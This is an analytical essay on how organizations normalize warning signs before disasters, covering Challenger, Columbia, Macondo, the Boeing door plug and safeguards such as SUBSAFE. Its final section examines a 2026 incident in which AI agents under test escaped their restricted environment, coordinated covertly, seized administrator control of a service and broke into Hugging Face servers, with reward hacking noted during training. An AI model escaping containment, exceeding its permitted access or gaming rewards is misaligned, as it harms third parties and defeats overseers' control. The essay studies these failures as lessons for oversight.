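Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. Their pooled estimate was 0.12 standard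 deviations. The bias is probably real, but it may often be smaller than Fischhoff's results suggest.

Hindsight is also less likely to distort some of the evidence from the disasters, because people recorded it beforehand. Before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol had recorded both its predicted maximum for O-ring erosion and nozzle-joint damage that far exceeded it, though people can disagree about how alarming that was.

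### Thousands of accepted hazards

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and punctured the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven. By then NASA was tracking 5,396 hazards on its list of critical items. It rated 4,222 as capable of destroying the shuttle and had granted waivers for 3,233 of those. More than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review.

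Only two hazards, the O-rings and the foam, ever destroyed a shuttle. If no others were dangerous, the dangerous share would be about 1 in 2,700. The real share was probably higher, because NASA may have been lucky with some of the others. Foam destroyed Columbia, but Spaceflight Now reports that investigators also found problems with its "bolt catchers", which trapped pieces of the bolts when the boosters separated. NASA had certified them by extrapolating from similar devices, without testing any flight hardware. The investigators had a few bolt catchers tested, and these fell short of the required safety margin.

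Investigators struggled to find the cause of the Columbia accident even though they knew something had gone fatally wrong. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes several lines of inquiry that turned up serious problems unrelated to the accident. The board's diagram of possible causes had 1,560 elements. Ten of those still open when the board published the report were in the "likely" column. An engineer looking for the most dangerous item before the flight would have faced a similar list without any wreckage to examine.

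One board member told TIME that many of the waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some. But a long list can hide the items that matter. According to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, Columbia flew with twice as many waivers for flaws in critical systems as Challenger. NASA later removed many of them, and Wayne Hale, the shuttle program's deputy manager, said getting rid of the "clutter" would keep managers focused on the real problems.

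The Columbia board also listed problems that it thought might be "weak signals" of future trouble. The shuttle then flew until 2011 without another fatal accident. Perhaps NASA fixed those problems, or perhaps they would never have caused a disaster. It is usually impossible to prove that a warning was right once people have acted on it.

### The cost of heeding every warning

Suppose a company logs 2,000 anomalies, and 1 in 200 would cause a disaster if ignored. Its reviewers flag 90 percent of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly flag only 10 percent of the harmless ones.

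| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 199 | 1,791 | 1,990 |
| Total | 208 | 1,792 | 2,000 |

If the company stops work for every flag, it will stop nine times for a dangerous anomaly and 199 times for a harmless one. Only 4.3 percent of the flagged anomalies are dangerous (9 ÷ 208), but that is nearly nine times the rate among all anomalies, so the reviewers' flags are useful. Still, a manager who looked into 20 of them would have about a 41 percent chance of finding nothing dangerous.

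Heeding every flag is worthwhile if a disaster would do more than about 23 times as much harm as a stop, because the company has to stop about 23 times to prevent one disaster (208 ÷ 9). Even if repeating the pressure test at Macondo had taken a full day, 23 such days would have cost BP about $23 million, far less than a blowout would. But redesigning the shuttle's booster joint would have grounded the fleet for an estimated two years. If NASA had done that for 23 separate warnings, one after another, the shuttle would have been grounded for 46 years.

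A company can usually do something between carrying on and stopping for two years. Suppose it runs a quick test on each of the 208 flagged anomalies, and the test is as accurate as the reviewers, with errors independent of theirs. The test would confirm about eight of the nine dangerous anomalies and wrongly confirm about 20 of the harmless ones. The company would then make about 2.5 false stops for each correct one, instead of 22, but it would miss two dangerous anomalies instead of one. Arnold Thompson's experiment on cold O-rings was a quick test of this kind.

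False alarms also change how people respond to the next warning. In *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, Schneier (2016) warns that false alarms can make a team less diligent. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) describe research on train drivers who, on some journeys, routinely passed one cautionary signal after another without getting a clear one. The drivers had largely stopped taking the cautionary signals seriously.

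### What 33 studies found

Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for papers on the normalization of deviance or of risk. They found 147 and kept the 33 that dealt with safety in high-risk industries. Fourteen were about health care, nine were about industries such as oil, chemicals and nuclear power, and ten were about other fields or several industries.

The papers discussed much the same themes in every industry, including production pressure, leadership, culture, badly designed procedures and the absence of bad consequences. The main difference was that eight of the nine papers on oil, chemicals and similar industries discussed people growing used to risk, while only three of the 14 on health care did. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that people in medicine may be less open about it because their profession tends to blame individuals.

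False stops are also harder to weigh in medicine, because withholding a treatment can kill a patient too. In most other industries, an unnecessary precaution mainly costs money. Clinicians often said they had departed from procedure to spare patients discomfort or to skip steps they thought did more harm than good.

This literature is weak evidence. Of the 33 papers reviewed, 21 used secondary data such as accident reports, and seven others were based on case studies. One person did all the coding for the review. The reviewers did not grade the studies' quality because they thought the usual tools were unsuitable for conceptual papers. They describe their own model of how deviance becomes normal as preliminary and untested.

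A bigger limitation for predicting disasters is that the review covers only papers that already use the concept. These papers show what writers associate with normalization of deviance, but not how often organizations with the same habits avoid disaster, which may be very often. In one of the papers, Bogard and colleagues say that shortcuts rarely lead to serious process safety problems and often help a company meet its targets.

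### When the term covers any broken rule

Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017) quotes Vaughan as writing that her explanation of Challenger involved "no rule violations, no conspiracy". Many later writers use her term almost only for rule violations. *The Normalization of Deviance*, a post on an Emory University website, advises leaders to teach staff how to approach "rule violators". Acord (2025), in *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm*, applies the term to soldiers and civilians in the US Army who tolerate bad practice in the name of efficiency. Even Sedlar and colleagues base it on repeated departures from standard procedures. Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* is closer to Vaughan in saying that the idea "isn't about rule-breaking per se".

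Using "normalization of deviance" for any routine rule-breaking arguably stretches the term, and it does little to help predict disasters, because people skip steps in every hospital and barracks. Some rules are broken mainly because the workplace is badly designed, as when health workers clean their hands less often because the washing stations are inconveniently placed. Looking for broken rules would also miss standards that an organization formally relaxed, as NASA did with the O-rings.

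### Six signatures and their counter-signs

A signature is an observable sign of normalization of deviance that someone could check for before a disaster. A useful signature must be less common where the anomaly is harmless than where it is dangerous, and it should be visible in documents written before anyone knew the outcome. Each signature also needs a counter-sign, an observation that would count against it, because otherwise a determined critic could find the signature anywhere.

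| Signature | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A limit moved after it was breached | New evidence about the hazard justified the change, beyond the fact that nothing had gone wrong |
| An anomaly explained without a test | Someone ran a test that could have proved the explanation wrong |
| The burden of proof placed on the objector | Managers stopped work over a concern that nobody had yet proved |
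| Information that stops below the decision-maker | The decision-maker received the doubts along with the conclusion |
| An assessor who depends on the assessed | The assessor has its own data and has ruled against the organization without being punished for it |
| Past success offered as proof | The organization has worked out how much risk its record can rule out, and whether conditions have changed |

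Engineers often have good reason to relax a safety limit that was too cautious, but a change made just after a breach is more suspicious. NASA, for example, began accepting O-ring erosion only after it had found eroded rings. Anyone with dated copies of a standard can look for such changes, including in AI developers' safety frameworks. A temporary waiver that nobody has reviewed for ten years has also changed the limit in practice.

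One warning sign is an explanation that nobody has tested. The Deepwater Horizon crew could have checked their "bladder effect" explanation against the pressure on the kill line. A test is useful only if it addresses the failure that people fear, and Thiokol's erosion tests did not address the failure of cold O-rings.

One warning sign is that people who suspect a danger bear the **burden of proof**. During Columbia's last flight, managers wanted engineers to prove that the foam strike was dangerous before requesting photographs of the wing, but the engineers needed the photographs to find out. The opposite can happen in the same organization, as when George Hardy at first deferred to Thiokol's advice not to launch Challenger.

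An auditor can check whether warnings reach the person who approves the work by asking that person to describe a known anomaly. Warnings may be blocked for ordinary reasons. Sedlar and colleagues cite a hospital where staff left recurring problems unreported because the online incident-reporting system was so slow and awkward. An informed decision-maker can still choose badly, as NASA headquarters did after its briefing on the seals in August 1985.

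One warning sign is an assessor that depends on the people it assesses. Before Columbia, the shuttle program paid for the safety staff who oversaw it, and its budget affected how much oversight it got. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia board, as saying that the program "should not be deciding its own margins". An assessor with secure funding can still be dependent if it gets all its facts from the people it is checking. The group that checked the shuttle's software avoided this by running its own tests.

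**Past success.** Sedlar and colleagues quote one of the managers responsible for the boosters, who explained after Challenger that NASA had come to expect erosion, so it was "no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight". They also cite a study by Dillon and colleagues, which found that NASA tended to report fewer anomalies as successful flights accumulated before both shuttle disasters. Dillon's team thinks that staff had stopped reporting familiar problems. Reports could also fall because engineers were fixing the problems, but then there should be a documented repair for each type of anomaly that disappears from the reports.

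All six signatures come from disasters, so finding them in those same disasters doesn't test whether they work. The bolt catchers show that an untested assumption can hide a real defect without causing a disaster. Nobody seems to have measured how often the signatures occur in organizations that stay safe.

How much the signatures reveal depends heavily on whether they are independent. Suppose that each one accompanies 60 percent of dangerous anomalies and 20 percent of harmless ones. Finding one would triple the odds that an anomaly is dangerous, raising the chance from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 67. Finding all six would multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729, if they were independent, and raise the chance to 79 percent. But signatures tend to occur together. For example, an assessor who gets all its facts from the engineers is unlikely to pass on doubts that the engineers left out. If the six overlapped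 so much that they were worth only two independent signs, the chance would be 4.3 percent, the same as for a flagged anomaly in the earlier example. That is enough to justify a day of testing, but it would be hard to persuade anyone to ground a fleet for two years over it.

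## Which safeguards have worked, and did the reforms last?

After Challenger, the Rogers Commission told NASA to create a safety office independent of the programs it checked. NASA opened one at headquarters in July 1986, but the safety offices at its field centers still got most of their money from the programs they oversaw. In 1990 Congress's auditors concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organization. In 1999 a review team warned that the shuttle program was using past success to justify more risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described this history in 2003, after NASA had lost a second shuttle crew.

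### Columbia

NASA's design rules did not allow the shuttle's fuel tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. Debris kept hitting the shuttle on every flight, leaving an average of 143 dents each time, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In 1988 debris knocked a tile off Atlantis, and the thick aluminum plate under the missing tile may be all that prevented a burn-through.

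Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the "bipod ramp", near the point where the tank joined the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off the left ramp on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures. In October 2002 one piece hit a booster. NASA's photo analysts wanted to classify this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve it before the next launch. Managers had classified every earlier ramp loss they knew of that way, but this time they only ordered a study, and its deadline slipped until after two more launches.

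NASA justified flying the shuttle by arguing that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. Linda Ham, a senior shuttle manager, attended the meeting where managers accepted this argument and did not question it. Three months later she wrote to her boss, "Rationale was lousy then and still is".

NASA was also trying to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004 to restore its credibility with the White House and Congress. This required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. The board thought the deadline had influenced the decision about the foam, although senior officials denied any undue pressure.

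Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and 82 seconds later a piece of foam hit its left wing. Analysts spotted the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. NASA and contractor staff made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. Wayne Hale, another shuttle manager, called the Defense Department, and its staff began looking for suitable equipment, but Ham had the effort stopped.

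Without pictures, engineers relied on a computer model called Crater. NASA had tested it on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the piece that hit the shuttle was about 1,200. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the model had overestimated damage in earlier tests. At a meeting on 24 January, an official told Ham's team there was "a lot of uncertainty" but no safety issue. The minutes did not mention the debris strike. Ham had already said there was not much anyone could do about damage, though nobody had studied the question. The board later described a rescue and a repair that might have saved the crew.

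The board concluded that "the causes of the institutional failure responsible for Challenger have not been fixed", as Spaceflight Now reported. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so the board's conclusion is not independent support for her theory. But the emails and transcripts in the board's report show the same pattern without her interpretation.

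Warwick reported that the board made 29 recommendations, 15 of them for NASA to carry out before flying again, and that it did not trust renewed vigilance to keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. NASA removed the foam ramp and began inspecting every shuttle in orbit. It then flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. By the method used earlier for Challenger, that record rules out only a risk above about 13 percent per flight, so we can't tell from it how well the reforms worked.

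### A certification law and four missing bolts

In December 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS, and required the FAA to approve each Boeing employee who did checks on the FAA's behalf. New models certified after December 2022 would also need a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts. Boeing had not finished certifying its last two MAX models by then, so Congress exempted them in return for two safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

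On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet, six minutes after takeoff. The panel was a door plug, which fills the space for an exit the airline does not need. Four bolts that should have held it in place were missing. All 177 people on board survived, eight of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News.

Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the door plug to repair rivets. Boeing's procedures reserved this job for certain technicians, but none of them was working when someone closed the plug. The National Transportation Safety Board explains in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* that nobody documented the work, so no inspector checked it. Broderick reports in *Alaska Flight 1282 Probe Spotlights Boeing And FAA Shortcomings* that Boeing and the FAA had both known about chronic problems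 at the company.

The 2020 law dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs, and the design of the door plug was not at fault. The accident is therefore weak evidence about whether the law would prevent another MCAS. But it involved manufacturing, which Congress had largely left alone even though Ed Pierson had warned about the same factory in 2018. His warnings fit this accident much better than they fit the two crashes.

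The FAA responded by capping MAX production at 38 planes a month. In June 2025 the NTSB said that Boeing and the FAA had both improved but still needed to get better at identifying manufacturing risks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025). That autumn the FAA raised the cap to 42 and let Boeing resume some of the final safety sign-offs on new MAXs, a job the agency had taken over in 2019.

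### Offshore rules since 2010

After the Macondo blowout, the Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service, partly because the agency had both promoted drilling and policed it. Separate offices took over revenue, leasing and safety. The safety office, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), issued stricter rules on blowout preventers and well control in 2016.

Each new administration has since revised those rules or proposed to. The Trump administration relaxed them in 2019 to remove what the Department of the Interior's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) called "unnecessary regulatory burdens". Under President Biden, BSEE said the 2019 rule had weakened safety, and in 2023 it reversed some of the changes. It kept others, including one that lengthened the time between some blowout preventer inspections from 14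 to 21 days, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. In February 2026, under the second Trump administration, BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) proposed revising the 2023 rule. The proposal would relax certain requirements, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*.

On 10 July 2026 the Department of the Interior merged leasing and safety again in a new Marine Minerals Administration. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, justifies the merger on the grounds that the two bureaus duplicated each other's management, the revenue office will stay separate, and existing safety regulations will remain in force. The department also argues that Macondo's root causes were mainly failures by companies rather than flaws in how the old agency was organized.

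That argument has some force, since BP and Transocean misread the test, but the old agency had not required it. Democratic lawmakers asked Congress's auditors whether the merger would collapse the "firewall" between development and safety, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office. Staffing levels may matter as much as structure. The two bureaus had 1,500 full-time employees under Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, and the administration has proposed cutting that to 874, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*.

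### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, has lasted more than 60 years. The Navy created it in June 1963, two months after the submarine Thresher sank on a deep test dive with 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that at least one brazed pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. Thresher had about 3,000 such joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last overhaul, a shipyard tested 145 of them, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found 14 percent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's joints were substandard.

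SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out and those that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. It works like this:

1. Before anyone opens or repairs one of these parts, someone has to authorize the work in writing.
2. The workers record what they did, test it and sign for it. The Navy calls these records "objective quality evidence".
3. Independent reviewers check the evidence. If it is missing, the Navy won't certify the submarine, however good the work was.
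4. Engineers who are not responsible for cost or schedule set the technical requirements and decide on any exceptions. A separate safety office carries out audits.
5. A senior official reviews the evidence and any dissenting opinions before sea trials, and there is another review before normal service.

Boeing also required workers to document the opening of a door plug, but it delivered the plane without that record. Under SUBSAFE, a missing record should keep a submarine in port. This safeguard can fail if nobody knows the work was done, so the Navy requires permission before anyone opens anything.

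From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost only the Scorpion, in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Naval Sea Systems Command says the Navy has never lost a certified submarine. The comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because most of the boats lost earlier were primitive and only three losses came after the Second World War. But even at the postwar rate of one every six years, the Navy would have expected ten losses in the next 60 years, and the chance of one or none would have been about 1 in 2,000. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation, though better designs and training probably account for some of the improvement.

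Success made the Navy complacent too. In the mid-1980s audits turned up faulty work, and a senior review found that people had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy found these problems because it was still auditing a program that had not lost a submarine in more than 20 years. It now plays trainees a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that by 2003 the Navy's nuclear propulsion program had taught more than 5,000 people about the Challenger accident, while NASA had not used its own accidents to train new engineers.

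### Confidential reports and separate investigators

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

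The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA took over as a neutral third party, running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, where analysts can call them with questions before removing their names and sending them a dated receipt. If the FAA later finds a violation, the receipt protects its holder from a fine or suspension, as long as the mistake was unintentional and the report was sent within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports and uses them to issue safety alerts.

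Because reporting is voluntary, the system can't measure how common a problem is. It also works only if someone acts on the reports. NASA had an anonymous system for its own staff too, but the Columbia board found that staff still had trouble getting dissenting opinions to senior managers.

Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1974. The NTSB investigates accidents but can't write rules or punish anyone, so it has no earlier decisions of its own to defend. This is why it could blame the FAA as well as Boeing for the door plug blowout. The disadvantage is that the FAA can reject the NTSB's recommendations.

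The NTSB also usually begins its work after an accident. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB reported that March that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close there 85 times in just over three years. The FAA already had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

### Written rules for stopping

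On the night before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers had to propose a temperature limit and defend it at the same time. Writing a stopping criterion in advance avoids this problem. Federal rules introduced after the Deepwater Horizon disaster require companies to submit their criteria for passing a negative pressure test before they drill. Companies must investigate immediately if pressure builds up during the test, and notify the regulator if the test fails. Under these rules, the 1,400 psi on the rig's drill pipe would have counted as a warning regardless of what the crew thought had caused it.

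But people can ignore a written rule. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the plane is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable below a set height, usually 1,000 feet in cloud. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews went on to land after about 97 percent of unstable approaches. Nearly all of those landings were safe, which made it easier to ignore the rule the next time.

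Medical trials reduce this problem by giving the decision to an independent committee. A trial in the late 1980s tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent sudden death after a heart attack. Its committee had set a limit for harm as well as for benefit. In April 1989 the committee stopped the trial of two of the drugs, after 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. Many doctors were already prescribing the drugs because they believed the drugs saved lives.

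### How much safer flying has become

In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk of dying on a passenger flight anywhere in the world.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death | Improvement on previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | – |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
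| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Flying became about 39 times safer, even though the last period includes both MAX crashes. It is hard to say how much of this is due to confidential reports or independent investigators, because over the same decades airlines also got more reliable engines, better simulators, and alarms that warn pilots about mountains and other planes. The improvement was fairly steady, so no single reform stands out. Still, investigators and pilots' reports helped show which alarms and training were needed, so the safeguards and the technology are not really rival explanations.

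### High-reliability organizations and Sagan's objection

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying high-reliability organizations by observing aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. On a carrier, officers give orders by rank in quiet periods. But when planes are landing, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In one often-told case, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day his superiors formally commended him.

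*Managing the Unexpected* (2001), by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, summarized the habits of organizations with good safety records. They look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch front-line work closely, prepare to recover from errors, and defer to expertise rather than rank. But most of this research began with organizations chosen for their good records, and others with the same habits may have had disasters.

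The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The military had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, so it looked like a success, but Sagan found a long list of near misses in its archives. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an air base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

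In that case the warning system created the danger. Sagan argued more generally that backups can make an organization less safe. If one inspector misses 10 percent of faults, two working independently will miss only 1 percent. But if each relies on the other and misses 35 percent, together they will miss about 12 percent. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they trusted Challenger's second O-ring. Sagan also found that secrecy and fear of blame had kept the military from learning from its near misses.

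The two sides studied very different work. A carrier's crew lands planes every day and sees most mistakes within seconds. Nuclear commanders can practice, but they can't learn from repeated nuclear wars. Sagan's evidence is a good reason to doubt that habits learned from constant feedback will work as well without it.

### What lasting safeguards need

SUBSAFE, the NTSB and the reporting system all keep some decisions away from the people responsible for output. A program manager can't exempt a submarine from SUBSAFE requirements to save time, and the FAA can't demand the name of a pilot who sent NASA a report. But NASA's reforms after Challenger left the shuttle program in control of the safety staff's funding, and each new administration has been able to rewrite the offshore drilling rules. Separation alone is not enough, though; the Navy also kept looking for problems when nothing seemed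 wrong.

Confidential reporting works best when there are many chances to notice a fault. US airlines operate about nine million flights a year, so a fault that occurs once in a million flights will occur about nine times a year. At the shuttle's 1985 pace of nine flights a year, the same fault would occur about once every 111,000 years. Someone must also be able to see the fault and survive to report it.

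SUBSAFE needs fewer failures to learn from because the Navy knows what it has to prevent and can test each joint against a physical standard. The program also benefits from slow change. The Navy revised its criteria 37 times in the first 11 years, but the manual that collected them in 1974 is still the basis of the program. When Boeing added MCAS to the 737, it could not learn how pilots would react to the system from decades of safe flights by earlier models. An organization with a new technology can separate safety decisions from the schedule immediately, but it can't use the Navy's experience to decide what to test.

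## Did OpenAI miss warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their restricted environment and entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI says the breach did not affect its customers' data.

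OpenAI had been receiving warnings for nearly seven weeks. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate, but they write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the earlier warnings were outside their scope and that they did not check OpenAI's report.

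### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of its models' abilities, so it turned off the safeguards that normally keep them from helping with cyberattacks. That is a sensible way to measure a dangerous ability, but it left OpenAI relying heavily on the restricted environment to protect everyone else. BP had taken a similar risk at Macondo when it removed the mud and relied on the cement.

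OpenAI also had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used these monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach.

Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, so they should not have been able to discuss anything.

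### The record from May to July

| Date | What happened | Who knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages through an internal software service and reached the internet without permission | One internal team saw some of this | Its report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the agents' message board | The staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
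| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents made the service fail | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or its significance | Took the service offline, blocked known weaknesses and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed, and agents were back on the internet within about a day | Nobody at OpenAI noticed | Let the tests continue |
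| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI noticed | Let the tests continue |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI knew about the break-in but not its own role | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | Another security alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI's security staff, then Hugging Face | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

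The decision of 27 June is the easiest to criticize. Agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before. The on-call staff apparently missed that, but they did find that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and using the service to move through OpenAI's network, which was serious enough by itself.

OpenAI has published the staff's advice but not their reasons. They may have found the alarm less surprising because a hacking test naturally produces activity that looks like hacking. In that case, the alarm was what Vaughan calls a routine signal. But the agents' task was to attack the software assigned to them, not the network they were running on. OpenAI's report does not link the advice to schedule pressure or competition.

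Stopping would also have been far less disruptive than grounding the shuttle, because OpenAI could have run the evaluation again a few days later. When the service failed a week later, OpenAI went without its cybersecurity tests for two or three days.

OpenAI's staff responded much more firmly to that failure. They revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported a flaw to the company that makes it. But they treated it mainly as a security hole, and OpenAI says it did not yet understand what the message board meant for its ability to contain the agents. The staff blocked the routes they knew about, but the agents found others. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the second breakout came two days after the clean-up.

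The restart on 7 July may therefore have mattered more than the advice of 27 June. If the on-call staff had stopped the test in June and OpenAI had resumed it a week later without understanding the problem any better, the agents would probably have got out anyway.

Delay may also have made the agents more dangerous, because cheating that nobody notices during training can lead to more cheating. OpenAI was still training the research model while agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and it later found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent earned a reward for copying a program that it was supposed to recreate. During one training run, agents probed the systems around them more and more often. By contrast, NASA's delay in fixing the booster joint exposed more crews to a bad design but did not make the design worse.

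OpenAI discovered its role in the breach partly by luck, a week after it ended. The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's own network. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials, which was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

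### Checking the six signatures

| Signature | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| A limit moved after it was breached | The test continued on 27 June although agents were breaking its limits | OpenAI never lifted those limits, and it tightened its controls in July |
| An anomaly explained without a test | OpenAI restarted its tests without understanding what the message board meant | OpenAI says it had tested the restricted environment, and the on-call staff correctly traced the alert |
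| The burden of proof placed on the objector | The test continued after staff had confirmed that the activity was real | OpenAI's report mentions no objector whom anyone overruled |
| Information that stops below the decision-maker | Leaders in July did not know what other staff had learned in May and June | None in OpenAI's report |
| An assessor who depends on the assessed | OpenAI's own staff ran the test, watched it and judged the alerts | OpenAI brought in outside researchers, but only after the breach |
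| Past success offered as proof | None in OpenAI's report | None in OpenAI's report |

The clearest match is that information did not reach the decision-makers. On-call staff knew on 27 June that agents had built a message board, but the leaders who handled the failure of the same service eight days later did not. OpenAI doesn't suggest that anyone hid it from them, so this looks like structural secrecy. The gap was wider than at NASA, where senior officials knew that the O-rings were eroding. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI began introducing a new process in September for reporting safety issues internally.

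Most of the evidence on the burden of proof comes from what OpenAI changed afterward. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which puts the burden on whoever wants to continue. If the rule had applied on 27 June and the alert had counted as severe enough, staff would have had to pause the test, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop ExploitGym. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. That could help, because people easily ignore written rules for stopping, as airline crews have shown.

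OpenAI's case looks more like the misread pressure test at Macondo, which was also a judgment that a few people made on the spot, than the full cycle that Vaughan found at NASA. One group of staff let one test continue, and another group shut down the service when the problem got worse. The record shows no official signing a document to accept the risk, and no series of reviews in which each decision became the precedent for the next.

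OpenAI may have come closer to normalizing cheating in general. Developers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way they did not intend. OpenAI describes it as a long-standing problem that affects every leading language model, and says it has fixed the vast majority of cases it has seen. If staff expect models to cheat, they may not be alarmed when another one does. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complained in July, "We have become numb to all this." But in the same post he praised OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment while it built new safeguards. The pause is good evidence that the company had not simply accepted the problem.

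### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI gave two slightly different answers on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying blog post, it wrote that they "should have", thereby admitting a mistake. It also acknowledged in the post that there were weaknesses in how it had escalated early warnings.

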